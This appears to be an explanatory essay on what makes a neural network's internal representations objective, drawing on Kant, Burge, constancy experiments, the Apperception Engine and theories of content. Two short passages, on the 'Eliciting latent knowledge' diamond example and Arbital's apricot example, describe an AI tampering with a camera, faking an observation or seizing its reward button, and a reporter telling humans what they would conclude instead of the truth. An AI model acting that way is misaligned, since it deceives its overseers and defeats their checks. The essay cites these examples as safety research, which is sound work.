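# What makes an AI system's internal representations objective or about the world

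## The question and two senses of "objective"

Artificial neural networks, the programs behind current chatbots and image recognisers, form internal states that seem to stand for things, such as the position of a piece on a game board, the location of a city, a colour, or a fact. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what these states represent. A state that becomes active whenever Paris comes up might stand for a city in France, or only for a pattern in text. The question is what would make such a state objective. "Objective" can mean that the state captures something that stays constant as the network's inputs vary. It can also mean that the state is right or wrong depending on how things are, independently of any input.

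A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit computes one number, its activity, from the numbers it receives from the previous layer, weighted by the strengths of the connections. The activities of one layer at one moment form a list of numbers called a vector. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, three fix a point in a room, and the four thousand numbers from a layer of four thousand units fix a point in a space of four thousand dimensions. Distance and direction work in such a space much as they do in a room, and a direction can correspond to a feature of the input. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the example of word vectors, in which one direction may correspond to gender and another to the relation between a country and its capital.

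Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token, a short piece of text that is often a word or part of one. The training program shows the network a stretch of text, compares its guess about the next token with the actual one, and slightly adjusts the network's connections to improve the guess, repeating this an enormous number of times. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes an old doubt about whether a system that only predicts tokens could have a world model, an internal structure that mirrors the entities and relations of a domain and guides the system's behaviour. The doubt arises partly because nothing in the training procedure refers to things like cities or colours. Researchers look for world models with probes and interventions. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a chosen feature from a network's internal activity. An intervention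 is a deliberate change to that activity, made to see how the output changes.

One early finding shows why the results need interpreting. In 2017 Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. They found that the activity of a single unit predicted whether a review was favourable as accurately as the best systems of the day. Li and colleagues treat that unit as a model of the writer's state of mind. But a paid reviewer who hates a kettle could write the same glowing review, letter for letter, as a customer who loves it, and the unit would respond in the same way to both. The unit is wrong about the paid reviewer if it stands for the writer's feelings, but right if it stands for the tone of the text.

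### Why representation requires the possibility of error

A representation, as the term is used here, is an internal state that stands for something and can be correct or incorrect about it. Its content is what it presents as being the case, or what it is about. Misrepresentation occurs when a representation is wrong about what it stands for. The definition includes the possibility of error because otherwise "standing for" something would mean only being correlated with it. A road map that shows a bridge where there is none is still a map of that river, but an incorrect one. A footprint can't be incorrect in this way. If someone fakes the print with a carved block, it carries information about the block, and only a person who takes it for the trace of a foot is mistaken.

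Machine learning researchers use the word "representation" far more loosely. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, describes the most permissive usage, in which any non-constant function of some data counts as a representation of that data. On this usage, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are, and every layer of every network represents its input, along with everything in the world that the input reliably varies with.

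Two of the review's cases show what this usage leaves out. Someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the image will at first reach left for a cup on the right. The natural explanation is that their visual system misrepresents where the cup is. But flipping an image destroys no information, so their internal states carry as much information about the cup's position as anyone else's, and a purely informational notion of representation cannot identify the mistake. In the other case, people see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose a brain region responds to certain outlets just as it responds to faces. Judged by information alone, the region correctly represents "a face or something face-like", and every apparent error counts as a correct representation of that wider category. The response to an outlet counts as a mistake only when we add that the region's task is to find other people.

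Baker and colleagues separate four questions that discussions of representation tend to conflate: whether a state carries information, whether that information bears on the system's goals, whether it is in a format that later stages could read, and whether later stages use it. They do not rank stricter usages above looser ones, and the loosest is enough for an engineer comparing two ways of compressing images. But if we use it to ask whether a state is about the world, the answer is trivially "yes" and rules nothing out. Tyler Burge's *Perception* likewise separates perceptual representation from the kind that information theory explains. Burge also distinguishes several types of objectivity, so there is reason to define that word too before looking at any evidence.

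### Appearances and things themselves

Immanuel Kant's contrast between appearances and things in themselves helps distinguish the two senses of "objective". In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, first published in 1781, he argued that space and time are forms of human perception and do not belong to things as they exist apart from it. On his view, everything people perceive in space and time is an appearance. Things in themselves exist whether or not anyone perceives them, and they affect the senses, but Kant held that people can only think about them, never know what they are like.

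The meaning of this doctrine is among the most disputed questions in Kant scholarship, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Transcendental Idealism*. Many of Kant's first readers took him to describe two kinds of object: appearances, which exist at least partly because of how people represent them, and things in themselves, which are distinct from appearances. Kant's contemporary Jacobi objected that neither kind could affect the senses. Things in themselves could not if the concept of a cause does not apply to them, and appearances could not because they would have to cause the very experiences on which their existence depends. In the 1960s and 1970s a group of scholars, of whom Henry Allison was the most influential in English, developed a different reading. On their reading, there is one set of objects, which can be considered either as they appear to beings with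 human senses or apart from the conditions of human sensing.

Kant's use of "objective" matches neither sense needed for the question about networks. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant* explains, he used "representation" for a very wide class of mental states, including sensations, which relate only to the person who has them. An "objective" perception relates to an object, and all the objects people can know are appearances. Kantian objectivity therefore concerns appearances, not things in themselves, which Kant held that people cannot know.

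The following two working definitions are this report's own adaptation of Kant's contrast to artificial systems. *Appearances* are the inputs through which a system encounters anything (text, images, sensor readings) and the regular patterns among them. *Things themselves* are whatever produces those inputs, as it is independently of the system.

An internal state is *objective relative to appearances* if it stays the same when one item is presented in different ways, differs between items whose further inputs would differ, and supports correct predictions of inputs not yet received. Perceptual constancy is a familiar example from human vision, where a white shirt still looks white at dusk. Items that no further input could distinguish count as a single item, because otherwise the definition would depend on facts about the source.

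An internal state is *objective relative to things themselves* if it has content whose correctness depends on what the source of the inputs is actually like, even where no input would reveal it. The unit in the review-reading network would meet this condition if it stood for the writer's feelings. It would then be wrong about the paid reviewer even if no text ever revealed the truth. A unit that stood for tone could be objective only relative to appearances.

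The phrase "as it is independently of the system" leans towards the reading of Kant on which there is one object and two ways of considering it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Van Cleve's objection to that reading, which is that considering him apart from the shoes he is wearing does not make him barefoot. Leaving a property out of consideration is different from denying it. Similarly, if a network's inputs leave some fact about their source open, it does not follow that the source, considered through those inputs, lacks the fact.

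There is precedent for borrowing from Kant selectively. *Kant and Cognitive Science Revisited* (Schlicht and Newen, 2015) sets aside his doctrine of appearances and things in themselves and tests particular Kantian claims about the mind against present-day cognitive science. The working definitions instead keep the contrast between appearances and things in themselves, but drop the claim that nobody can know things in themselves.

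### Two rings that no sequence of moves tells apart

A small example shows how much the two senses can differ. A network sits in one cell of a two-cell ring, where one cell shows 0 and the other shows 1. It reads its cell's number and can step left or right, and either step takes it to the other cell. In a ring of four cells that show 0, 1, 0, 1 in order, every step also changes the reading, because both neighbours of each cell show the opposite number.

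So no sequence of moves distinguishes the rings. In both, the network reads its starting number after an even number of steps and the other one after an odd number of steps, whatever the mix of lefts and rights. Suppose an engineer trains one network in each ring to predict the next reading, and gives both the same initial connection strengths, starting readings and sequence of moves. The training data are then identical, so training makes the same adjustments to both networks and they end up identical.

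The example illustrates a general result. *Simple Agents Learn to Find Their Way* (2012) considers agents that explore graphs, or networks of places, whose nodes have no distinguishing labels. An agent can always visit every node of such a graph, but it cannot always construct the map, because graphs with different shapes can look the same to it at every step. Such indistinguishable graphs share a "minimum base", a smaller graph to which each reduces. Merging the two 0 cells of the larger ring, and its two 1 cells, produces the smaller ring.

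The simplest network that predicts perfectly needs two internal states, one for "the reading is 0" and one for "the reading is 1", and a rule that switches between them at every step. These states are objective relative to appearances, equally so in both rings. The number of cells is a fact about things themselves that never shows up in an input. In the small ring, it would be natural to say that the state for 0 stands for the only 0 cell, and in the large ring, that it stands for either of two, but the network is the same in both. So if the two copies differ in what they represent, the difference lies outside them, in the ring around them, their training history, or the purposes of whoever built them.

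The two copies might have the same content. Both might represent only what the rings have in common, namely that the reading is now 0 and that a step will change it, in which case their content would be limited to appearances. The example doesn't rule this out, but it does rule out holding both that the copies differ in content and that content depends only on what goes on inside a network. Theories of what determines content disagree about which of these two claims to reject.

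Another network uses four internal states, more than it needs to predict the readings. It starts from the same cell each time and counts its steps modulo four, adding one for each step right and subtracting one for each step left. It predicts every reading correctly, because even counts go with one number and odd counts with the other. In the ring of four, its four states match the four cells one to one, and a researcher with a probe could read the network's exact position from them. In the ring of two, the same network has two states for each cell, and the difference between those two states corresponds to nothing in the ring. Internal states can therefore match the source perfectly in one setting but not in another, without any difference inside the network or in anything that training rewarded.

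What belongs to appearances can change, however, because it depends on what a system can sense and do. *Simple Agents Learn to Find Their Way* notes that an agent can break such symmetries if it has some means of marking a node. Suppose the network has a piece of chalk, marks its cell and takes two steps to the right. In the ring of two it would find the mark again, but in the ring of four it would need two more steps to reach it. The size of the ring now affects the network's inputs, so a network that learned to predict them would need internal states that reflect that size.

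### What an outside observer can find out

We can investigate whether a network's states are objective relative to things themselves, even if Kant was right that things in themselves are unknowable. In the working sense, things themselves are only what lies behind the inputs of one particular system, and a person observing that system has other inputs. For example, whoever built the rings can count the cells. Kant would class this as more knowledge of appearances, since a ring of cells is an object in space, but that would not undermine the experiment.

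Within the world of appearances, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Kant allowed a second, everyday contrast between how an object strikes the senses and how it is "in itself" in an empirical sense. The rainbow people see is a coloured band, while the rainbow in itself, in this everyday sense, is a collection of water droplets whose sizes and positions science can study. A researcher who records both a network's inputs and their source is in a similar position. They can change the source while keeping the inputs the same, for example by exchanging one ring for the other, or they can give the network misleading inputs and check whether its internal states follow the inputs or the facts.

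Researchers can make this comparison only where their instruments can measure both sides. Even complete knowledge of both sides does not show what a state stands for. The builder of the rings knows the number of cells, every reading and every connection strength, but could still be unsure whether the network's states are about cells at all.

Several lines of work on AI already depend on this kind of distinction. Li and colleagues, for example, build it into their definition of a world model. They separate the world, *W*, from the data, *X*, that an observation function α produces from it, and they note that research with probes does not always do so. A function *f*₁ maps the data to the network's internal activity, and a simple function *g*, such as a linear probe, maps that activity to a model *M*. The activity contains a world model if some simple or humanly understandable function φ maps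 the world directly to the same result, so that φ(*w*) = *g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) for every state *w* of the world. In one of their examples, *W* is a real living room, *X* is the camera feed from a robot vacuum cleaner, and *M* is the robot's position on a floor plan.

If two states of the world yield the same data, the right-hand side of the equation must be the same for both, so an exact world model of this sort can never distinguish them. It captures only the differences in the world that affect the data. This applies to both the rings and the paid reviewer. Li and colleagues allow for approximate matches, and the sincere and insincere reviews would account for some of the mismatch, because the human label for the writer's feelings would differ between them and the network's reading would not. The equation doesn't determine whether that mismatch is an error by the network or a limit of what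 it models.

The distinction matters in practice for AI safety. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what a camera in the vault will show. Some plans would keep the diamond safe, while others would let a thief take it and tamper with the camera so that the picture looks the same. The researchers want to train a "reporter", an added component that answers questions about the predictor's internal state. One possible reporter translates what the predictor represents about the room. Another infers what a human would conclude from the video. The two give the same answers on every training example that humans can judge correctly, and differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool people. A predictor that predicts how tampering will affect the picture must represent the tampering somewhere inside, which makes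 this case more hopeful than that of the rings, where the size of the ring leaves no such trace.

Arbital's *Environmental goals* makes the corresponding point about what an AI system pursues. In its example, people want an apricot on a plate, but they train the system with a reward signal that an observer sends on seeing one. The system could get the same signal by making a convincing fake or taking control of the reward button. *Environmental goals* describes the problem as pointing the system at a hidden cause of its sense data instead of at the data.

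The source is less clear for language models. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) distinguishes the text, which is what the model observes, from the hidden environment states that gave rise to it. It predicts that models that learn from text will recover abstract and causal relations better than precise quantities or perceptual detail. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) instead treats the source as the compressed picture of the world in human writers' heads. These proposals need not conflict, since the world shapes the writers and the writers produce the text, but they set different standards of correctness. A state that reflects a universal human mistake is accurate if the source is what people believe, but wrong if the source is the physical world.

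The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith sets a stricter standard. Drossbucket's *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022) quotes a passage in which a user tells a computer to copy a file to a USB stick, and a trickster swaps the stick just before the computer does so. The computer copies the file to the wrong stick. Smith argues that it cannot grasp that anything has gone wrong, because it cannot distinguish "what is in the drive" from the particular object there. He reserves the word "judgment" for a kind of understanding that includes the ability to tell appearance from reality. Objectivity relative to things themselves requires that the correctness of a state depend on the source, but it does not require the system to grasp that dependence.

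Fazi (2025), in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, takes up Kant directly and argues that a language model builds "a world" out of the relations among its internal representations, which is not "the world" that people share. When a model invents a citation, the error exists for the human reader, but for the model the output is true so far as it coheres with its other encodings. Fazi thus grants language models something close to objectivity relative to appearances, but not the other kind. Denson (2025), in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, objects that generative AI acts within "this, the only world" and makes no separate ones. Denson argues that readers can call the citation an error only if they already suppose that the model's words concern a world they share with it.

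Neither argument settles what the model's internal states are about. Denson's argument is about sentences, and a sentence can be false for its readers even if nothing inside its producer stood for anything. A random string of letters, for example, can happen to spell out a falsehood. Fazi is right that it takes a human to notice the invented citation, but a failure can occur without anyone noticing it, as when a heart fails with no doctor present. The comparison with a heart holds only if something about a network, its history or its surroundings sets a standard that its states can fail to meet, as the function of pumping blood does for a heart.

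## Accounts that look to how a system orders its inputs

One family of theories explains objectivity by how a mind or machine organises its inputs. A system can tie many passing impressions together as impressions of one lasting thing, and on these theories that is what makes them impressions of an object at all. Such theories most easily explain objectivity relative to appearances. Whether they can also explain objectivity relative to things themselves depends on what further claims they include.

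### Kant, Strawson and Gareth Evans on what makes an object

Someone standing close to a large house sees the door, then a window, then the roof. They could have looked in another order, and they take all three to exist at the same time. Someone who sees a clean jumper and later sees it muddy takes the jumper itself to have changed in that order. The impressions alone don't reveal this difference, because in both cases they arrive one by one.

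*The Apperception Engine* (Evans, 2022) uses the example of a jumper to explain Kant's solution, which is that people connect their impressions under rules. A rule that wallowing in mud dirties clothes means that the jumper was clean before it was dirty, whereas no rule requires someone looking at a house, Kant's own example, to see the roof after the door. Kant accordingly describes an object as something in which the appearances "are necessarily connected". This necessity distinguishes an object from a mere habit of association. Anyone who takes what they see to be a house is committed to its having a back that they would see if they walked round, whatever they have looked at so far.

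The twentieth-century British philosophers P. F. Strawson and Gareth Evans required more than well-ordered impressions. They held that someone has the idea of an objective world only if they can conceive of things as existing unperceived, and so can distinguish an experience from its object. Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, quote Evans's version of the contrast, in which the experience is merely "an event in the subject's biography" and its object is part of the world.

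Suppose someone walks down a street and the music from a neighbour's radio fades. To think that the song is still playing, they need some idea of a place where it plays, and of themselves as having moved out of earshot. Otherwise, to them, the music would simply have ended. Strawson also required a thinker to have general principles for counting a body as the same one over time, according to a review of Tyler Burge's *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

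### A program built on Kant's theory

Richard Evans, a computer scientist, worked with colleagues to turn this part of Kant's philosophy into a program, the Apperception Engine. It takes a stream of sensor readings and writes a theory of what lies behind them, in explicit rules that people can read. Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019), in *Making sense of sensory input*, argue that predicting the next reading is only a sign of having made sense of the stream. A theory that makes sense of it also posits objects that persist and that change according to general laws, and some of those objects may never register on the sensors. The theory must satisfy four conditions of unity:

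- *Spatial unity:* a chain of relations links all the objects.
- *Conceptual unity:* constraints tie the concepts together, for instance by stating that every sensor is either on or off and never both.
- *Static unity:* everything that holds at one moment satisfies those constraints jointly.
- *Temporal unity:* causal rules lead from each moment to the next.

In a task Richard Evans works through in detail, two light sensors, *a* and *b*, register shades of grey. The input is fifty noisy readings in a row, with nothing to show which belong to the same moment, so the program has to group them into moments. Each reading either shares a moment with the one before it or comes later, which allows 2⁴⁹ groupings, or about 563 trillion. A small neural network sorts the readings, each coded as three binary digits, into two classes, *p* and *q*, which amount to a sensor being on or off. A third component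 produces the rules by which *p* and *q* change.

The program searches for the grouping, the sorting and the rules together, and rejects any combination that breaks a unity condition. Of the remaining combinations, it favours those with shorter theories and those whose sorting schemes put fewer different readings in the same class.

Beneath the noise, the two sensors repeat a cycle of three moments: both are in *p*, then *a* is in *q* while *b* stays in *p*, then *b* is in *q* while *a* is back in *p*. The program's theory places three sensors in a ring and has *q* pass from each to its right-hand neighbour at every step. The third sensor, *c*, never supplied a reading. The theory includes it to hold *q* at the one moment in three when neither *a* nor *b* does. The program also fills in a shade of grey for *c* at each moment, though any shade of the right class would have worked.

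The readings do not show that a third sensor exists. A ring of six places, with four unseen sensors and *q* in two opposite places, would give the same readings for *a* and *b*. So would a theory with no unseen sensor and a special rule that *a* switches to *q* whenever both sensors are in *p*. Brevity counts against the ring of six, but whether the shortest theory is true depends on the world the readings come from.

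Coherence alone doesn't guarantee even objectivity relative to appearances. Richard Evans describes a degenerate theory that puts every reading in the same class, *p*. Under this theory nothing changes, so it needs no rules of change, and it meets all the unity conditions. Only the preference for finer sorting rules it out. He adds that the program can generate an endless series of increasingly complicated unified theories, and that Kant gives no guidance on how to choose among them.

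The unity conditions still help a system predict readings it has not received, at least in small and orderly domains. *Making sense of sensory input* tested the program on five kinds of task, including nursery tunes, objects that pass out of view, and the sequence puzzles found in intelligence tests. With inputs of less than 300 bits, the program reached human level on the puzzles and clearly beat the neural networks it was compared with. Its performance became noticeably worse when the researchers switched off any one of the four conditions, as *Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (2020) also reports.

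The program is given some of its objects, however. Each reading comes labelled with the sensor that produced it, while Kant's perceiver would have to work out that there were lasting things at all. The program also only partly meets Strawson's and Gareth Evans's demand. Sensor *c* exists unperceived, and the theory gives it a place to exist in. But the theory treats *c* as one more sensor and contains nothing about perceiving, so it does not distinguish an experience from its object. One has to compare the theory with the input to tell that the program invented *c*.

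### Whether a language model has a world of its own

Fazi's claim that large language models build "a representational world within" also rests on the idea that a system brings many inputs into one ordered whole, though these models are not given explicit rules and named objects. In a 2024 article, which *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* quotes at length, Fazi calls this process "synthesis", a term borrowed from Kant. The resulting unity is that of a structure and requires no self. In Fazi's view, a model's words have no referents because the model has no senses that could connect them with outside things. Fazi later compared this to structuralist linguistics, in which a sign gets its place from other signs and not from an external thing.

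Denson replies that there is only one world and that language models intervene in it. This reply draws on the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued in 1974 that the idea of incommensurable conceptual schemes makes no sense. Davidson held that we can recognise something as language only if we can understand part of it. This is a problem for Fazi, who insists that language models produce real language and not an imitation. If readers can recognise the output as language, they already understand much of it as talk about things they know, and it is hard to see why it should be about some other world.

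Fazi answers that conceptual schemes can differ without differing totally. Thomas Kuhn, one of Davidson's targets, came to hold that translation fails only for particular groups of related terms, which leaves communication possible. This is a fair defence against the charge of relativism. But if most of a model's terms translate into ours, then most of its "world within" presumably has the same subject matter as our own talk, which is close to what Denson wanted. It is also doubtful that a system without senses must lack referents, since someone who has only read about Carthage can still be wrong about it.

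In the two-sensor task, the program's theory of three sensors in a ring is coherent, and in that respect it forms a small internal world. An engineer could open the apparatus and look for a third sensor. If there were none, the theory would be false on Denson's way of thinking, while on Fazi's there would be nothing outside for it to be false about. The theory is equally coherent either way, so its coherence can't decide between the two views.

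### Burge on constancy

Burge's *Origins of Objectivity* locates the beginnings of objectivity in the senses, at a level far more basic than thought and language. A sensory state is a perception, and so can be accurate or inaccurate, when it comes from a constancy mechanism, a process whose output tracks one property of a thing while the stimulation from that thing varies. For example, a person who walks around a square table gets a different retinal image with every step but still sees one square table. Burge holds that such constancies are sufficient for perception and conjectures that they are also necessary.

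Frogs illustrate the difference that constancy makes, because their feeding response follows the size of an object rather than the size of its image on the retina. According to the philosopher Peter Schulte, whose summary of the research Adams and Maher quote, scientists once thought that the response depended almost entirely on nerve cells, nicknamed "bug detectors", that respond to small dark spots moving across the retina. Further experiments showed that frogs usually ignore a small spot if a large, distant object causes it, but respond to a large spot if a small, close object causes it.

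Constancy is hard to achieve because the stimulation mixes several causes. Ganson, Bronner and Kerr, in *Burge's Defense of Perceptual Content*, explain that the intensity of the light from a surface depends on both the strength of the illumination and the share of it that the surface reflects. The same is true of colour. In the simplified example below, each lamp gives out red, green and blue light in different amounts, and each surface reflects a fixed percentage of each. Multiplying the amount by the percentage for each colour gives the light that reaches the eye.

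| Surface (red, green, blue reflected) | Under a white lamp (100, 100, 100) | Under an orange lamp (100, 50, 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Orange card (80%, 40%, 20%) | 80, 40, 20 | 80, 20, 5 |
| White card (80%, 80%, 80%) | 80, 80, 80 | 80, 40, 20 |
| Grey wall (20%, 20%, 20%) | 20, 20, 20 | 20, 10, 5 |
| Blue wall (20%, 40%, 80%) | 20, 40, 80 | 20, 20, 20 |

An orange card under the white lamp and a white card under the orange lamp both send 80, 40, 20 to the eye. No process that uses only the light from the card could tell the two cards apart. A grey wall behind the card makes it possible, because the ratio of the card's light to the wall's doesn't depend on the lamp. The ratios are 4, 4, 4 for the white card under both lamps, and 4, 2, 1 for the orange card.

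But the ratios are reliable only if the wall is grey. If the white card is in front of the blue wall under the orange lamp, the wall sends 20, 20, 20, as a grey wall would under white light. The ratios are now 4, 2, 1, and the whole scene sends the same light as an orange card in front of a grey wall under a white lamp, so a visual system that judges the card's colour correctly in one scene must misjudge it in the other.

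Visual systems deal with this by favouring the causes that are likely in ordinary surroundings. Burge calls the regularities in this process "formation principles". The perceiver doesn't apply these principles, and nothing in the visual system represents them, any more than the solar system represents Kepler's laws. This is his main disagreement with Strawson and Gareth Evans, who held that a perceiver must be able to think about the preconditions of objectivity. Their view would imply that young children and most animals can't perceive anything as part of the world.

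The formation principles also explain why Burge does not rely only on how a system orders its inputs. The likely causes of an input depend on the environment, and the inputs alone do not determine which possible cause a state represents. On his account, the content of a perceptual state depends on causal relations to the things around the perceiver, and on which of those things matter to the animal when it eats, finds its way or flees. The same internal process could therefore have different content in a creature with a different history and surroundings, just as the identical networks in the rings of two and four cells could differ in what they represent. Burge's theory thus covers both senses of "objective". The constancy mechanism keeps a state steady while inputs vary, and relations to the environment determine what the state is right or wrong about, even when no input would reveal the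 mistake.

### Whether constancy separates perception from sensation

Burge holds that constancy separates perception from mere sensation, which he thinks registers information without representing anything. Adams and Maher use the example of shivering to argue that it does not. Shivering has the function of indicating that the body's core temperature has dropped, and it can be in error, since an animal may shiver when no drop has occurred. Burge nevertheless counts such responses as non-representational. Adams and Maher think the only difference is that shivering concerns the animal's own body while constancy concerns something further away, and they see no reason why distance should matter. An image on the retina is as real as the table that causes it, so a mechanism that separates the two has not separated appearance from reality.

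Burge replies that scientists can explain a mere sensory response without mentioning accuracy, and that adding accuracy conditions adds nothing to the explanation. But to explain how people see a definite surface when the light is ambiguous, and why they suffer the particular illusions they do, psychologists describe what the visual system gets right in normal conditions and wrong in others. The white card in front of the blue wall is one such case. This reply makes explanatory usefulness the mark of representation and treats constancy as evidence of that usefulness. People can still dispute which explanations could do without talk of accuracy.

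Ganson and colleagues argue that perception does not require constancy. People see how far away things are partly from small differences between the images in their two eyes. This seems to be a clear case of perception, they argue, because the visual system must go well beyond flat images, yet it does not depend on a constancy mechanism. Burge answers that distance constancy does exist, since a red circle and a blue square can look equally far away despite their different effects on the eye. Ganson and colleagues reply that psychologists do not count every kind of stability as a constancy. A grey surface looks the same shade when its shape changes, and nobody calls that lightness constancy. The term applies when the system has to separate causes that are mixed together in the signal, such as the lighting and the surface.

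This is a good objection to the claim that all perception requires constancy, but it is weaker against the idea that constancy is one way for perception to become objective. It also narrows down what to look for in an artificial network. A steady response is not enough, because a unit whose response never changes would also count as steady.

Adams and Maher's second objection is that something is about the world in its own right only if it can modify its behaviour when it is inaccurate. A person who ought to keep quiet can notice the lapse and stop talking, but a window that ought to be shut cannot shut itself. They argue that constancy mechanisms alone cannot correct themselves either, and so would represent only in a borrowed sense, as a road map does. This test is hard to apply to artificial networks. A network's errors do lead to changes in its connections during training, but a separate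 program makes those changes, and they stop when training ends if the connections are then fixed.

### Constancy in artificial vision networks

Researchers can find out what a network's constancy depends on by training the network to achieve it and then altering the scenes. In *Deep Neural Models for color discrimination and color constancy*, Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2020) used computer graphics to show an object floating in a simple room with six coloured patches on the back wall. Each object had one of 1,600 surface colours, and the network had to name that colour. One set of networks trained on scenes under many natural lights, from a pool of 279, and another trained on scenes under a single standard daylight.

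Flachot and colleagues then tested both sets of networks under four new lights. The networks trained under varied lights reached a median accuracy of 80%, compared with about 0.06% for guessing among 1,600 colours. The networks trained under one light had a median accuracy of zero, so evidently they had not needed to separate the surface from the light to learn to name surfaces under that light.

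The researchers also trained linear probes on each layer of the successful networks. Constancy rose steadily from the first layer to the last, so the separation did not happen at any single stage. Other network designs named the colours even more accurately, but their internal arrangements of the colours resembled human judgements of colour similarity much less. Networks can therefore achieve similar constancy with quite different internal arrangements.

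Flachot and colleagues then tested the networks on scenes with misleading surroundings. Median accuracy fell to 40% when they removed the six patches, and to zero when they cut out the object and pasted it into a room under a different light. The errors tended to be larger when the two lights differed more, with a correlation of 0.59. This is what one would expect of networks that judge an object's colour in relation to its surroundings.

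Six years later, a more direct comparison with people gave a similar result. *Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model* (Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner, 2026) tests a network trained to estimate the surface colour at every point of an image on a task that twenty people had already done in virtual reality. They had memorised a grey toy lizard and then had to pick it out from five lizards under coloured light. Choosing the lizard with the right surface colour scores 100, and choosing the one that sends the same light to the eye as the grey lizard did under neutral light scores 0.

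The network scored almost perfectly in ordinary scenes, though the researchers had fine-tuned it on those scenes. They then recoloured the surroundings to counteract the light, as the blue wall does in the example above. In the indoor scene, the network's score dropped by 87 points and the human score by 76. Outdoors, the drops were 78 and 73. The network and people differed more when the researchers only added objects in opposing colours to the outdoor scene, where people lost about 14 points and the network lost 64. But over all conditions, the network resembled people more closely than did any of the six other methods tested, several of which rely on one simple rule, such as taking the brightest point to be white.

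The network's answers depend heavily on surroundings, but this doesn't show that it never represented surfaces. Given the human results, the same reasoning would imply that people don't see the colours of surfaces either. If people misperceive the lizard, then a large drop in the network's score is compatible with the network misrepresenting the lizard too.

Constancy can also vary from one property to another within a single system. *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested 155 models that process both images and text, and found that their performance on shape constancy differed from their performance on colour and size constancy. Such a model may be objective relative to appearances about a plate's shape but not about its colour, so it makes little sense to ask whether the model is objective in this sense in general.

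### What the ordering of inputs leaves undecided

Suppose a probe finds a state in a vision network that occurs for a white card under every ordinary lamp and for no other card. The state can also be used to predict, for example, how the card will look when someone changes the lamp. The way the network orders its inputs then makes the state objective relative to appearances, within the range of scenes where the pattern holds.

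The state might stand for the card's surface, which reflects all colours of light equally. It might instead stand for a relation within the image, in which the light from the card has the same balance of colours as the light from its surroundings. The two always occur together in front of a grey wall, but in front of the blue wall one can occur without the other. If the network behaves as those of Flachot and of Heidari-Gorji did, its state then follows the relation within the image. The state is therefore wrong if it stands for the surface, but still right if it stands for the relation, in which case it was never about anything beyond appearances. More tests of the same kind would show more exactly how the state responds, but both interpretations would fit any result.

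Burge would look at where the system normally operates and what its states normally respond to there. For these networks, one could also look at the training, in which Flachot and colleagues marked each answer against the surface colour they had assigned to the object when they made the picture. That gives a reason to call the wrong answers errors about the surface, but that reason comes from how people trained the network, not from how the network orders its inputs.

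## Accounts that look to causes, training and use

Another family of theories holds that something outside a network makes its states right or wrong. Supporters ask what causes a state, what the system uses it for, and why evolution or training produced it. These theories can explain objectivity relative to things themselves fairly easily for animals, but less easily for language models, because almost all their input is text.

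### Information, use and the possibility of error

Most of these theories share two conditions, which *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) calls the information condition and the use condition. A state meets the information condition if it reliably carries information about some feature. It meets the use condition if that information guides what the system does, so that changing the state would change the behaviour in a way that fits what the state supposedly represents. For example, when a language model continues "The keys to the cabinet", a state that differs between singular and plural subjects carries information about grammatical number. The model uses that information if switching the state from plural to singular makes it write "is" instead of "are". Researchers test for information with probes and for use with interventions.

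Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, sets a stricter use condition. The system must be able to exploit the information, doing so must enable robust behaviour towards the feature (behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances), and the state must play a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Without such limits, almost anything would count as representing almost anything else. A paper map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but people use the map to navigate the streets, so it represents only the streets.

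Yetman argues that language models sometimes meet all these conditions, and therefore do more than look up memorised answers. But a feature of text can satisfy the conditions as well as a feature of the world can, and Yetman deliberately takes no position on which of the two the models represent. A state that met the conditions would come close to objectivity relative to appearances, since robust behaviour usually needs a state that stays the same while circumstances vary. The state might still not be about anything beyond appearances.

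Information alone also can't explain how a representation could be wrong, as the example of people seeing faces in electrical outlets showed. In an example that Millière and Buckner use, a nerve cell in a frog fires when a fly goes past, and the frog snaps. Sometimes a bee sets off the same cell. If the cell represents whatever sets it off, its content is "fly or bee", and the frog has made no mistake in snapping at the bee.

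The mathematics of information makes this worse. Yetman uses mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: *I*(*R*, *z*) = *H*(*R*) − *H*(*R*|*z*). *H*(*R*) is the uncertainty about the state *R*, and *H*(*R*|*z*) is the uncertainty that remains once the feature *z* is known. Suppose a fly is in view at 40 moments out of 100, a bee at 10 and neither at 50, and the cell fires for every fly and every bee and at no other time. The cell fires half the time, so *H*(*R*) is one bit. Knowing whether there is a fly or a bee removes all the uncertainty, so the cell carries one full bit about "fly or bee". Knowing only whether there is a fly leaves some uncertainty about the 60 moments without one, because the cell fires at 10 of them. The cell therefore carries only about 0.61 bits about flies. If a state stood for the feature it carried the most information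 about, the cell would stand for "fly or bee", and the frog could never be wrong, even when a bee set off the cell.

The use condition doesn't help by itself either, because the frog snaps at bees too. Snapping is the right response to flies and the wrong one to bees only if snapping is for something, such as getting food. Most of these theories therefore appeal to function. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, explain the usual account using the heart. Its function is to pump blood because pumping blood helped past animals survive and reproduce, which is why hearts still exist. Similarly, the frog's cell has the function of responding to flies if natural selection preserved it for doing so. It then misrepresents when it fires at a bee. A cell can even misfire often and still have its function, since an animal may be better off "detecting" many absent predators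 than missing a real one.

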